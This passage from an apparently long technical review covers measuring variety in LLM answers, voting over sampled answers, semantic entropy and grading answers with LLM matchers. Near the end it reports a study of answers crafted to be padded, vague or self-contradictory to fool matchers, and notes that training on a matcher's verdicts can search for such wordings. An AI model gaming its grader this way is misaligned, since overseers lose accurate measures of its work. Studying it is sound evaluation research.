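| Density-based clustering of embeddings | 5 |
| Mixture model, with shortened embeddings | 42 or 44 |
| LLM labels for what each answer compares time to | 144, or 78 without one model that answered in lists |

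None of these counts is two, and the weaver and its relatives appeared in only 3.3% of the answers. But the river appeared in 90.2%. A metaphor that appears once adds one group to the count, and so does one that appears 2,000 times, so a count of 144 groups does not show that the answers are varied.

One remedy is to take the exponential of the entropy over classes, which gives an "effective number" of answers. This number is ten if ten answers are equally common, and close to one if one of them dominates. It still depends on what counts as one answer. On 750 newer metaphors from 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues got 6.23, which fell to 1.86 after they left out responses that offered several metaphors to choose from.

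In their experiment with prompts, telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled one embedding measure of variety, from 43.7 to 120.2. But the effective number of ideas, calculated from an LLM's labels, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance. The most common idea became less dominant, but much of the embedding measure's increase may have come from new wording for the same ideas.

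Wright and colleagues use the same effective number, and count two single claims as the same when each entails the other. To compare models fairly, they reduce the samples so that each covers a similar share of the claims its model could make. By this measure, most model families have become more varied since 2022. GPT-5 averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, more than five times as many as GPT-4o, while the top pages of a Google search averaged 3,110. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, and giving models search results increased their variety.

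When Wright and colleagues instead measured the average cosine between whole responses, as *Artificial Hivemind* did, most of these patterns disappeared. Model size and search results no longer made a visible difference, and few models showed any progress over time. GPT-5 still stood out, with an average cosine 0.2 lower than GPT-4o's, but it is hard to say what that difference means for a reader.

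The count of claims is easier to interpret, but it has its own bias. Every false split adds a class, so a model that words its claims in more ways, or packs more detail into each, will seem to know more things. If GPT-5 does this more than GPT-4o, part of its fivefold lead comes from the entailment test.

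## Sorting many answers into groups and taking a vote

Grouping answers can show how varied they are and can also help choose one. If a model answers the same question many times, a program can group the answers by meaning and return one from the largest group. An error in the grouping can then change which answer the user sees.

Suppose that a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times:

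- "Sydney": four times
- "Canberra": three times
- "It is Canberra, in the ACT" (the Australian Capital Territory): three times

By exact wording, Sydney wins with 4 votes to 3 and 3. By meaning, Canberra wins by 6 to 4. The discrete semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over classes, falls from

$$-(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 1.09$$

to

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4) \approx 0.67$$

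Canberra wins the vote only if the test of sameness ignores the extra detail. A strict test, which requires each answer to entail the other, would put the two Canberra wordings in separate groups, and Sydney would win again.

### Votes for extracted answers

Self-consistency, the original version of this vote, avoids the problem by counting only final answers that a program can compare exactly. If *a*₁ to *a*ₘ are the final answers from *m* samples, the winner is

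$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if sample *i* gave the answer *a* and 0 otherwise. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is", so two different calculations that both reached 18 counted as two votes for 18. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on the GSM8K word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the sample's probability, adjusted for length, gave 74.1%, so a simple count did just as well.

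A majority vote fails when the model gets a question wrong more often than right. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by cutting off each line of reasoning after three-quarters of its length and having the model finish it again. An answer gets more weight if the model reaches it again. On a set of olympiad science questions, the open model GPT-OSS-120B reproduced correct answers 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3% of the time.

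To see why this helps, suppose that there is one correct and one wrong answer, and that a share π of the samples start out correct. A sample that switches between the two answers gives both the same weight, so only the repeated answers matter. With enough samples, the correct answer wins if

$$\pi\, r_C > (1-\pi)\, r_W$$

where *r*꜀ and *r*ᴡ are the rates at which correct and wrong answers come back. With the rates above, the correct answer needs only about 25% of the samples instead of more than half. Real questions have many possible wrong answers, so the 25% is only an illustration. Across five models and four mathematics and science benchmarks, the method reached the best accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

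This kind of weighting helps less when a model makes the same error every time. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, therefore pooled votes from different models. Of 586 teams of strong and similarly capable models, 92% were more accurate than their best member voting alone with the same number of samples, but the average gain was only 1.3%. The researchers tested only multiple-choice and mathematics questions, where a program can decide by rule which answers agree.

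### Votes on free text

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) extended voting to free text by putting all the samples into one prompt and asking the model to choose the most consistent one. This needs no explicit groups. In one example, the answer is a list of names, and no two samples give the same list. The model picked the list whose individual names appeared most often across the samples.

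With eight samples, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% on GSM8K this way, compared with 90.4% with ordinary voting and 85.7% with a single greedy answer. On TruthfulQA, where ordinary voting does not apply, the share of answers that an automatic grader rated truthful rose from 62.1% to 67.7%. Shuffling the samples made little difference. But with 16 samples, accuracy on GSM8K fell and the model's choices agreed less often with the actual majority. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because language models count imperfectly and have trouble with long prompts.

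The model may also choose answers for reasons other than agreement. For summaries, asking it to pick the most detailed sample instead of the most consistent one improved scores further. Better scores on free text are therefore weak evidence that the most common meaning was correct.

*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) measured how often the chosen sample belongs to the true majority. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the MATH benchmark, the chosen sample was in the majority 72% of the time, compared with 64% for a random pick. Accuracy was 44.8%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary voting. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the chosen sample was in the majority 91% of the time, compared with 84% for a random pick.

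Oh and Lee's own method adds six special tokens to the end of each answer and trains them to produce similar embeddings for answers that reach the same result. With it, the smaller Llama chose an answer from the majority group 94% of the time and matched ordinary voting's accuracy. The advantage nearly disappeared on long answers, where it averaged 65.2, compared with 64.8 when the model itself picked the answer.

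Other methods use existing embeddings or word overlap. *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) describes an early approach that picks the answer with the highest total similarity to all the others. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) groups the embeddings and treats the largest group as the majority. *Semantic Voting* (2025) keeps only the largest group, then scores its answers by how well they fit the consensus.

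Voting can help only if the samples differ. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026) tested three models with two to three billion parameters, taking up to 64 samples per prompt. On 50 maths problems, voting raised accuracy by 10 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. In a test of one of the models on 200 problems, the gain was 8.5 percentage points. On open-ended prompts, such as requests for ideas or explanations, the gain was at most 0.30 points on a ten-point quality scale.

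Ahmed and Elafifi attribute this to almost all the open-ended answers to a prompt falling into one group. A model that had not been trained to follow instructions gave more varied answers, while a larger model with that training did not, so they blame the training rather than the models' size. Increasing the randomness of sampling made the answers worse by 0.64 points.

Some of this uniformity may come from the grouping method. The program merges the closest answers first, then more distant ones, and sets the cutoff at the largest jump in distance between successive merges. A single very odd answer can cause that jump, which puts all the other answers in one group even if they make different claims. Ahmed and Elafifi repeated the analysis with a fixed threshold to check for such effects. But a fixed threshold doesn't correct for their use of all-mpnet-base-v2, which rated texts and their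 negations as very similar in Nikiema and colleagues' tests.

### Pairwise verdicts that do not form groups

Voting requires groups that do not overlap, but a judge that compares two answers at a time may not produce them. Take the Apollo answers (a) "20 July 1969", (b) "July 1969" and (c) "1969". Suppose the judge counts two answers as the same if one lacks a single level of detail, but not if it lacks two. It then matches (a) with (b) and (b) with (c), but not (a) with (c).

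Kuhn and colleagues' procedure compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group. If (a) comes first, (b) joins it and (c) stays apart. If (c) comes first, (b) joins it and (a) stays apart. If (b) comes first, all three form one group. Each result occurs in two of the six possible orders. The discrete entropy is 0.64 for two groups and 0 for one, so a program could report either some uncertainty or none from the same three answers.

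The order can also decide a vote. Suppose a model gives the launch date, "16 July 1969", four times, the correct "20 July 1969" three times, and "July 1969" three times. The judge accepts "July 1969" as the same as either full date:

| First sample | Groups | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| "16 July 1969" | 7 and 3 | The launch date, which is wrong |
| "20 July 1969" | 6 and 4 | The correct date |
| "July 1969" | One group of 10 | No particular day |

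Yi Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, notes that Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on order. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) still uses the procedure. The first ungrouped answer starts a new group, and every remaining answer whose embedding is similar enough to that first answer's joins the group.

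Small differences between embeddings can add up along a chain of answers. If each answer has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the next, the similarity between the first and last answers can fall to 0.62 after two steps and 0.22 after three. After four it can be negative, which is lower than the typical score for unrelated texts.

It is hard to say how often LLM judges are inconsistent in this way. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) looked at a related problem, in which a judge prefers one summary to a second and the second to a third, but not the first to the third. Four judges did this in only 0.8% to 4.1% of cases overall, but the failures were concentrated in a few documents. Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing is a different task, but if the same pattern holds, a low average could hide a few questions whose answers are grouped unreliably.

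### The paradox of the heap

The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, is a similar puzzle that dates from antiquity. Taking one grain of sand from a heap still leaves a heap. If that is always true, then repeating the step shows that a single grain is a heap.

Suppose a judge considers two estimates close enough to count as the same if they differ by no more than 1%. It accepts "1,000 people" and "1,010 people" as the same, then "1,010" and "1,020". If the series continues, the number doubles after 70 steps of 1%. A program that sorts these estimates must either put them all in one group or separate some neighbours that the judge considers the same.

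A better judge would not fix this problem, because the judge already applies its rule correctly. Someone has to choose a boundary or give up on separate groups. Random errors by the judge can also break transitivity, but these are easier to correct. The main repairs differ in which of these problems they address.

### Following every link, or requiring every link

The simplest fix is to put two answers in the same group if any chain of accepted pairs connects them. Computer scientists call these groups connected components. The order of the answers no longer matters, and (a), (b) and (c) always end up together. In the paradox, this corresponds to accepting that one grain is a heap.

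Following every link works well if the judge almost never makes a false merge. Suppose that ten answers form two true groups of five, and that the judge wrongly accepts 2% of the pairs that cross between them. There are 25 such pairs. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them joins the two groups is

$$1 - 0.98^{25} \approx 0.40$$

False splits do much less damage. If the judge wrongly rejects 20% of the pairs within a group of five, the group gets divided less than 1% of the time, because the remaining matches usually still connect all five answers. The method therefore suits a strict judge, whose errors are mostly false splits.

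The opposite fix is to require every pair in a group to match. *ModeX* (2026) describes an ordinary majority vote this way, as finding the largest set of answers that all agree with each other. But if a matches b and b matches c, while a does not match c, then {a, b} and {b, c} both qualify, and b still has to be assigned to one of them. Wrongly judging a single pair to be different can also break up a correct group. For free text, *ModeX* replaces the yes-or-no links with the amount of wording that two answers share, then repeatedly divides the answers in two. This makes the vote depend on wording again, so paraphrases with few words in common may be put in different groups.

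### Treating the verdicts as noisy

Liu assumes that true groups exist and that the judge makes random errors about them. It accepts a pair from the same group with probability *p* and a pair from different groups with a lower probability *q*. The method, called spectral clustering, looks at the whole pattern of verdicts:

1. An LLM judge compares every pair of answers. Let *E* be the table of verdicts, with 1 for "same" and 0 for "different".
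2. The program computes the matrix *L* = *D* − *E*, where *D* lists on its diagonal how many links each answer has.
3. It takes *K* eigenvectors of *L*, where *K* is the number of groups. These give each answer *K* coordinates.
4. It puts answers with similar coordinates in the same group and computes the entropy from the sizes of the groups.

If the true groups have no links between them, all members of a group get the same coordinates. A few wrong links move the coordinates slightly, but usually not enough to merge two groups. Liu proves that, for a fixed number of groups of similar size, the error in the entropy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of answers *n* grows.

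This repair requires a value for *K*, which Liu suggests estimating by checking how well different values predict held-out verdicts. The guarantee also applies to large samples, while most studies of semantic entropy use about ten answers.

The most doubtful assumption is that the errors are random. A judge that treats "Canberra" and "It is Canberra, in the ACT" as different answers will probably do so for all nine pairs in the example. The verdicts then form three clean groups, spectral clustering would return the same three, and Sydney would win the vote. Spectral clustering would not help with (a), (b) and (c) either, because the judge in that case follows a consistent rule.

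### Degrees of similarity instead of groups

Another option is to do without groups. Some philosophers hold that "this is a heap" can be true to a degree, and several measures of uncertainty treat sameness of meaning similarly. McCabe and colleagues describe one that Zhen Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024. It links every pair of answers with a weight, the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of a rescaled version of *L*, the measure is

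$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_i)$$

Each completely separate group produces one eigenvalue of zero, which adds 1 to *U*, so *U* equals the number of groups when the groups are clear. For (a), (b) and (c), with weights of 1 for accepted pairs, 0 for the rejected pair and 1 for each answer with itself, the eigenvalues are 0, 1/2 and 7/6. This gives 1.5 meanings regardless of the order of the answers, which describes them better than a count of one or two.

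A graded measure can detect uncertainty, but a vote must also return an answer. The usual choice is the answer most similar overall to the others, which favours vague answers. In the vote on the Apollo dates, if identical answers have a similarity of 1 and the two conflicting dates have a similarity of 0, "July 1969" gets the highest total once its similarity to each full date exceeds 0.25. That answer is true, but it does not say which day.

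### Meanings that are surely or possibly the same

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, use disagreement between judges to show where the boundary is unclear. They train five small add-ons, called adapters, for one model and ask each resulting version whether two answers to a question are the same. Two answers are "surely" the same if all five versions classify them as the same, and "possibly" the same if at least one does. This resembles the view that something is definitely a heap only if it counts as one on every reasonable way of drawing the line.

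The number of meanings counted depends heavily on the grouping method. On 500 questions from CoQA, the strict rule gave an average of 2.83 meanings per question. The loose rule, which also groups answers linked by a chain of matches, gave 1.32. Grouping the same answers by embeddings gave 1.46 at a similarity threshold of 0.5 and 3.22 at 0.8.

Manchingal and colleagues also counted the questions on which at least one group contained both an answer that matched the reference and one that did not. The loose rule produced such groups on 62% of questions and the strict rule on 38%. Of 40 sampled cases from the strict rule, 31 were correct groupings, such as "Five" with "5", where the check against the reference was too literal. Seven were real errors that merged answers with different levels of detail, such as "a friend of his" and "a man named Stephens". If the sample is typical, the strict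 rule made such an error on about 7% of questions.

The program then uses the strict groups in a cautious vote. Each of the five versions assigns a total probability to every meaning. A meaning's lower probability is the lowest of its five totals, and its upper probability is the highest total plus the probability of any answers that the program never wrote out. The program gives a single answer only if one meaning's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every other meaning. Otherwise, it usually returns several. These bounds apply to the probability of a meaning, not to the probability that two answers are equivalent.

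On CoQA, the program gave a single answer for 31% to 48% of questions, depending on the base model, and 91% to 96% of those answers were right. If it had always given its best answer, 74% to 78% would have been right. Some increase in accuracy is expected when a program can skip hard questions. The approach assumes that disagreement between the five versions reflects real uncertainty, but they share a base model and may repeat its mistakes about meaning.

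### How well the groups match a person's

None of these repairs guarantees that the groups match what a person would choose. McCabe and colleagues' comparison with a human annotator, on a dataset that they call POTATO, included embeddings as well as entailment. The embedding methods chain together answers whose cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) is within a fixed radius. These are results for questions that drew answers with several meanings:

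| Method | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows index | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Entailment, NLI model | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

Pairwise agreement counts all pairs of answers, while the Fowlkes–Mallows index counts only pairs that the method or the annotator put together. Normalised mutual information measures how well one grouping can be predicted from the other. A different method scores best on each measure, so the table does not show that entailment is clearly better than well-tuned embeddings. But embeddings are riskier without tuning. Increasing the radius from 0.05 to 0.15 allows chains of neighbouring answers to merge groups with different meanings, and the normalised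 mutual information falls by more than half.

The corresponding figures for questions with only one meaning are harder to interpret, because pairwise agreement falls from 0.80 at a radius of 0.1 to 0.76 at 0.15. A larger radius should merge more answers, which should increase agreement with an annotator who put them all in one group. The treatment of outliers might explain the drop, or some of the questions may have had more than one meaning. The false-split rates of about 20% for GPT-4o-mini and 11% for the NLI model come from the same column, so they are also less certain.

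### Meanings that ten samples miss

Even perfect groups give a misleading entropy if the sample is too small. Suppose a model can give answers with five meanings, where the second most common is half as likely as the first, the third is one-third as likely as the first, and so on. The rarest meaning would appear less than once in ten samples on average. The usual calculation gives unseen meanings a probability of zero, so it tends to make the model look too certain.

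McCabe and colleagues confirmed this by comparing entropies from small samples with entropies from 100 samples, across five models and four datasets. Entropies from ten samples were too low on average. To correct them, they borrowed a method from ecologists, who estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they catch. If many species turn up only once, there are probably others that nobody has caught yet.

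For *n* answers in *k* classes, of which *f*₁ contain a single answer, the estimated number of classes is

$$\hat{S} = \frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

Suppose seven answers are "Canberra", two are "Sydney" and one is "Melbourne". Then *k* is 3 and *f*₁ is 1, so the estimate is 30/9, or about 3.3 classes. A correction from ecology uses the same idea to adjust the entropy. Here it reduces the observed probabilities by a tenth to allow for unseen answers, and it gives extra weight to rare classes, which a small sample is likely to miss. The entropy rises from 0.80 to about 1.00.

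The formula divides by zero if every answer is in its own class. In that case, McCabe and colleagues use Lin and colleagues' graded measure *U* instead. Otherwise, they use whichever of the two gives more classes. This method came closest to the 100-sample entropy in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On biomedical questions answered by a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, the mean squared error fell from 1.79 to 0.69.

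The number of classes was more useful than the entropy for detecting wrong answers. When McCabe and colleagues allowed for statistical uncertainty, only *U*, the combined class count and another graded measure could plausibly rank first among the eleven measures. Ordinary semantic entropy ranked somewhere between seventh and eleventh.

In a follow-up, *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) try to rely less on classes that appear only once. They look for a value of the unseen probability that, if assumed, makes the expected unseen probability come out the same. In simulations with ten samples, their method had the lowest average error whenever there were more classes than samples. A version of it ranked third among the methods they compared for detecting wrong answers from language models.

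All these corrections assume the answers were grouped correctly, but false splits raise the entropy. Suppose all ten answers mean "Canberra" but the judge wrongly separates one with unusual wording. The true entropy is 0, but the usual calculation gives 0.33. The ecological correction raises this to 0.53 because it treats the lone answer as a sign of more unseen meanings. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that false splits can make the final estimate too high. Their 100-sample reference values don't reveal this error, because they come from the same kind of automatic grouping.

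## Matching an answer to a reference with a language model

Grading avoids some of the problems of grouping outputs by meaning, because a grader compares each output with one fixed reference answer. The test doesn't have to be transitive, or even symmetric. It still depends on which differences matter, and many researchers now let a language model decide which ones do.

### Judging an answer and matching an answer

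The term "LLM judge" covers two tasks. In one, the model receives a question and an answer and decides whether the answer is correct. In the other, called answer matching, it also receives a reference answer and compares the given answer with it. Chandak and colleagues use "judge" only for the first task.

A language model can check an answer against a reference even if it could not have answered the question itself. For example, if the reference date for the Moon landing is "20 July 1969", a model can reject "16 July 1969" just by comparing the two dates. Judging that answer without the reference would require knowledge of the correct date.

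Having a reference answer makes a large difference for small models. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on numerical questions about perovskite solar cells, for which the researchers had computed the right answers. With the reference, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right verdict 99.4% of the time and Qwen3-14B, a small open model, 88.4%. Qwen3-14B accepted 10.3% of the wrong answers with the reference and 45.7% without it. Without the reference, it estimated the accuracy of the systems it was grading at 48.4%, when the true figure was about 20%.

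Matching an output to a reference is sometimes no easier than checking the output directly. Suppose the question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop. Checking for a loop is quick. Matching the output to a reference network means deciding whether the two have the same structure under different labels, which computer scientists call graph isomorphism. Chandak and colleagues describe this problem as NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has proved that, and in 2015 László Babai announced an algorithm for it that is much faster than exponential time. Their example still works without the claim, because many different networks contain a loop and even a fast comparison with one reference could reject a correct output.

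### What a matching prompt decides

Researchers have to write down which answers the matcher should accept, and each instruction is a decision about when two answers mean the same thing. The prompt that Chandak and colleagues used is an unusually explicit example.

Its main rule is that the response must contain at least as much information as the reference. If the reference is "20 July 1969", an answer that adds the Sea of Tranquility passes, while "July 1969" and "1969" fail. If the reference is "1969", the full date passes. Under Ellinger and Groh's rule, "1969" would pass in the first case and the full date would fail in the second, so two graders following different rules can disagree without either making a mistake.

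The response may also be more specific than the reference, so "Labrador" passes for "dog". The prompt instructs the matcher to check only whether the response matches the reference, not whether it is correct, so "16 July 1969" passes for "1969" even if the day is wrong.

A response may also include other correct answers. This is reasonable when a question has several, but a matcher that does not assess correctness can't distinguish a second correct answer from a guess. For example, "20 or 21 July 1969" contains the reference, but whether it passes depends on whether the matcher treats the second date as an extra answer or as a failure to choose.

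A language model can accept paraphrases of the reference, including most aliases. If the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", for example, it can accept "the FBI" or "F.B.I." *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of matching to score forecasts for this reason. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), exact matching rejected all 33 answers that the researchers had reworded without changing the meaning. Searching for the reference string would also credit answers that reject it, such as "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", an example from *Not One Belief* (2026).

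For numbers, Chandak and colleagues allow a relative error of less than 1%. If *r* is the response and *a* the reference, the response passes when

$$\frac{|r - a|}{(r + a)/2} < 0.01$$

This relative tolerance allows for rounding, but the verdict can depend on the units. An answer of 20.3 °C fails against a reference of 20 °C because the error is 1.5%. In kelvin, the same temperatures are 293.45 and 293.15, so the error is only 0.1% and the answer passes. If the reference is zero, even an answer of 0.000001 fails. A matcher that applied the rule to years would accept "1988" for "1969".

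Other prompts use different criteria for a match. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark about sensor data from industrial robots, gives full, half or no credit. To get even half, an answer has to identify the cause or parameter named in the reference, but it can word the repair differently. This suits an engineer looking for a fault. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) accepts answers that contain either more or less information than the reference, so "1969" and "20 July 1969" would presumably match whichever one was the reference.

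### Agreement beyond chance

To find out whether a matcher works, researchers compare its verdicts with those of a grader they trust. The percentage of matching verdicts can mislead. If 70% of the answers are right, a program that passes everything agrees with a perfect grader 70% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore use Scott's π, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

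Here *P*ₒ is the share of answers on which the two graders agree, and *p* and *q* are the shares each grader marks correct. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at chance level gives 0.

Suppose that two graders each pass 70 of 100 answers and agree on 90 of them. Then *P*ₑ is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, and

$$\pi = \frac{0.90 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.76$$

For the program that passes everything, the average of 0.7 and 1 is 0.85, so *P*ₑ is 0.745 and π is about −0.18.

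Many other studies use Cohen's kappa, which calculates chance agreement from each grader's own pass rate instead of their average. Chandak and colleagues avoid it because, for a given level of raw agreement, kappa rises as the graders' pass rates move apart, so a grader could score better by being too lenient.

### Results on mathematics

Chandak and colleagues first graded answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. For these, a rule-based verifier can supply the trusted verdict. They compared it with several ways of grading the same model:

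| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Matching by DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Judging by DeepSeek v3, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option shown separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice, with all options shown together | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, taking the option the model finds most probable | 0.07 |

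The small matcher did far better than a judge about 400 times its size because it had the reference answer. DeepSeek v3's score rose from 0.72 to 0.98 when it was given the reference too.

Showing the options separately gave an estimated accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from matching. The two estimates were close even though its π was only 0.43, because errors in the two directions nearly cancelled in the average. In ordinary multiple choice the errors did not cancel, because 85% of them were questions that the model got right with the options but could not answer without them.

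These figures measure agreement with a program, on answers that are mostly numbers and formulas. Answers in ordinary language needed human graders.

### Results on questions in ordinary language

The researchers took questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks and removed the options. For MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, DeepSeek v3 rated whether each of the 12,000 questions made sense without its options, and filtering on these ratings left 5,500. The researchers drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and gave 200 to each of four models. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, all on advanced science, so the four models each answered every question, which gave 792 responses.

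Two of the paper's authors graded each set independently, using web search and calculators. They spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each GPQA-Diamond question, which had four responses. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one correct answer. The comparison uses the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that met both criteria.

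On these questions, recent large models used as matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Even Qwen3-4B came close. Models that judged without the reference did clearly worse, and more than 80% of the strongest ones' errors came from accepting wrong answers.

The human graders also worked from the reference, because they could not be experts in every subject. The experiment therefore shows that a model can match answers as a careful person does, but not how often the reference is wrong. If a judge correctly disagreed with a faulty reference, the comparison would count that as an error.

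The filtering also limits the near-human agreement to questions with one specific answer, and many questions that people ask a chatbot don't have one. The first filtering step alone removed 54% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, and law, psychology and history lost many of theirs. In GPQA-Diamond, 64% of the questions survived, so Chandak and colleagues' statement that filtering cut the data by more than half is true only of MMLU-Pro.

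### Questions with several correct answers

One solution is to store all the correct answers, as Saparina and Lapata (2025) do for ambiguous questions in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. In one example, a passage describes the states that held power in Silesia, and a user who has just asked about Bohemia asks what other state ruled Silesia. Greater Moravia, the early Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire are all defensible answers.

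A small LLM judge checks which of the model's answers match which references. Recall is the share of references matched by an answer, and precision is the share of answers that match a reference. Suppose the references are three states, including Greater Moravia. If the model's only answer is "Greater Moravia", its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/3. If it lists all three states and adds a wrong one, its recall is 1 and its precision is 3/4.

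Keeping the two scores separate also deals with answers that list several guesses. Each wrong guess lowers precision, whereas a grader giving a single verdict has to either accept the whole answer, wrong guesses included, or reject it all. But someone has to find all the correct answers in advance. Saparina and Lapata allow for at most five, and an open question such as "How can I save money?" has far more.

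### Why rankings change

An error-prone scoring method could still rank models correctly if its errors affected all of them equally. Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models by multiple choice and by answer matching, and the two rankings differed. On GPQA-Diamond, scores dropped by more than 20 percentage points without the answer options, and the best of these models, all from 2025 or earlier, reached only 60%.

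A model can use clues in multiple-choice options to pick the right one without knowing the answer. When Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give 10%. In one question the correct option was much longer than the others, and in another it was the only one without a unit.

Models may differ in how much they gain from such clues and from ruling out bad options. Suppose one model can answer 60 of 100 questions without seeing the options and another can answer 56. With the options, the first also gets a quarter of its remaining 40 questions right, and the second gets half of its remaining 44 right. The first now scores 70 and the second 78, so the weaker model ranks higher.

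In the comparison, several small commercial models rose, including GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while some open models fell. Chandak and colleagues suggest this is because companies tune commercial models for chat, where there are no answer options, but they did not test this explanation.

The choice of matcher mattered much less. Replacing DeepSeek v3 with Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B produced no statistically significant change in the ranking. Matching was also no more expensive than multiple choice. Models wrote longer responses when they saw options, often solving the problem first and then working through the choices, and the extra text cost about as much as running a matcher, or more.

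### Long, vague and contradictory answers

Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could raise its score by writing answers designed to pass. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, did. They had two models answer questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond in a plain style and in three altered ones:

- a long answer with padding
- a vague answer that mentions several possibilities when the model is unsure
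- an answer that states the correct solution early and contradicts it later

Four matchers then compared the answers with the references, once with a yes-or-no verdict and once with a score from 0 to 1.

The alterations mostly lowered scores. In one example, the plain answer gives the wavelengths of light from a lithium ion as one-ninth of hydrogen's. The vague version gives only a factor "related to the square of the atomic number". A matcher that requires an answer to contain as much information as the reference should reject the vague version.

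According to the main text, plain answers did better in every comparison except those with one matcher, Gemma-2-2B, on GPQA-Diamond. The detailed results for vague answers on that benchmark are more mixed. Vagueness lowered the average in 11 of 16 combinations of matcher, answering model and question type with yes-or-no verdicts, but in only 9 of 16 with graded scores. Where vagueness raised the average, the increase was small, at most 0.3 standard deviations.

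On individual questions, a vague answer also outscored the plain answer less often with yes-or-no verdicts (at most 9.4% of the time) than with graded scores (between 13% and 49%). This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 counts as a success on the graded scale but could not change a yes-or-no verdict. Still, partial credit does give vague answers a way to score higher.

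Gemma-2-2B was far too lenient and sometimes accepted every answer in a set. Its size can't be the whole explanation, since an even smaller Qwen3 model matched mathematical answers almost perfectly. Anyone using a small matcher to save money should therefore test that model on the kind of question it will grade.

Khatore and colleagues used the same instructions for every question and did not adapt them to the matcher. Someone who searched for wordings that fool a particular matcher might succeed much more often, and training a model on a matcher's verdicts can act as such a search.

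### Entailment as a cheaper grader

If the response only has to contain what the reference contains, entailment in one direction is enough. Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, put the question in front of both texts and use an NLI model to estimate the probability that the answer entails the reference. They then add a flag *m*, which is 1 if the exact reference string appears in the answer and 0 otherwise. With *s* for the entailment probability, the estimated probability that the answer is correct is

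$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 s + w_2 m)}}$$

They set the two weights on a separate set of questions and pass an answer if the result is above 0.5.

The test used 3,000 answers from five models. Three people graded each answer. The NLI model alone and GPT-4o each agreed with the majority grade on 83.6% of answers, and the NLI model with the flag agreed on 84.5%. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 89.9%, but that figure does not appear in the main results.

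A small model from an older family did about as well as GPT-4o at a tiny fraction of the cost, but GPT-4o had to reply with a single digit and could not reason first. Under the same restriction, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored only 56%. The results also imply that about 73% of the answers were correct, so a grader that accepted every answer would have scored about 73%. Agreement between pairs of human graders was mostly above 95%, well ahead of all the automatic methods.

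### How closely matchers agree with people

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) made a much broader comparison, in which 54 models graded 1,994 answers against references. Each model compared the answer and the reference twice, in different orders, and the researchers averaged its scores. Three people with relevant expertise also graded each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1.

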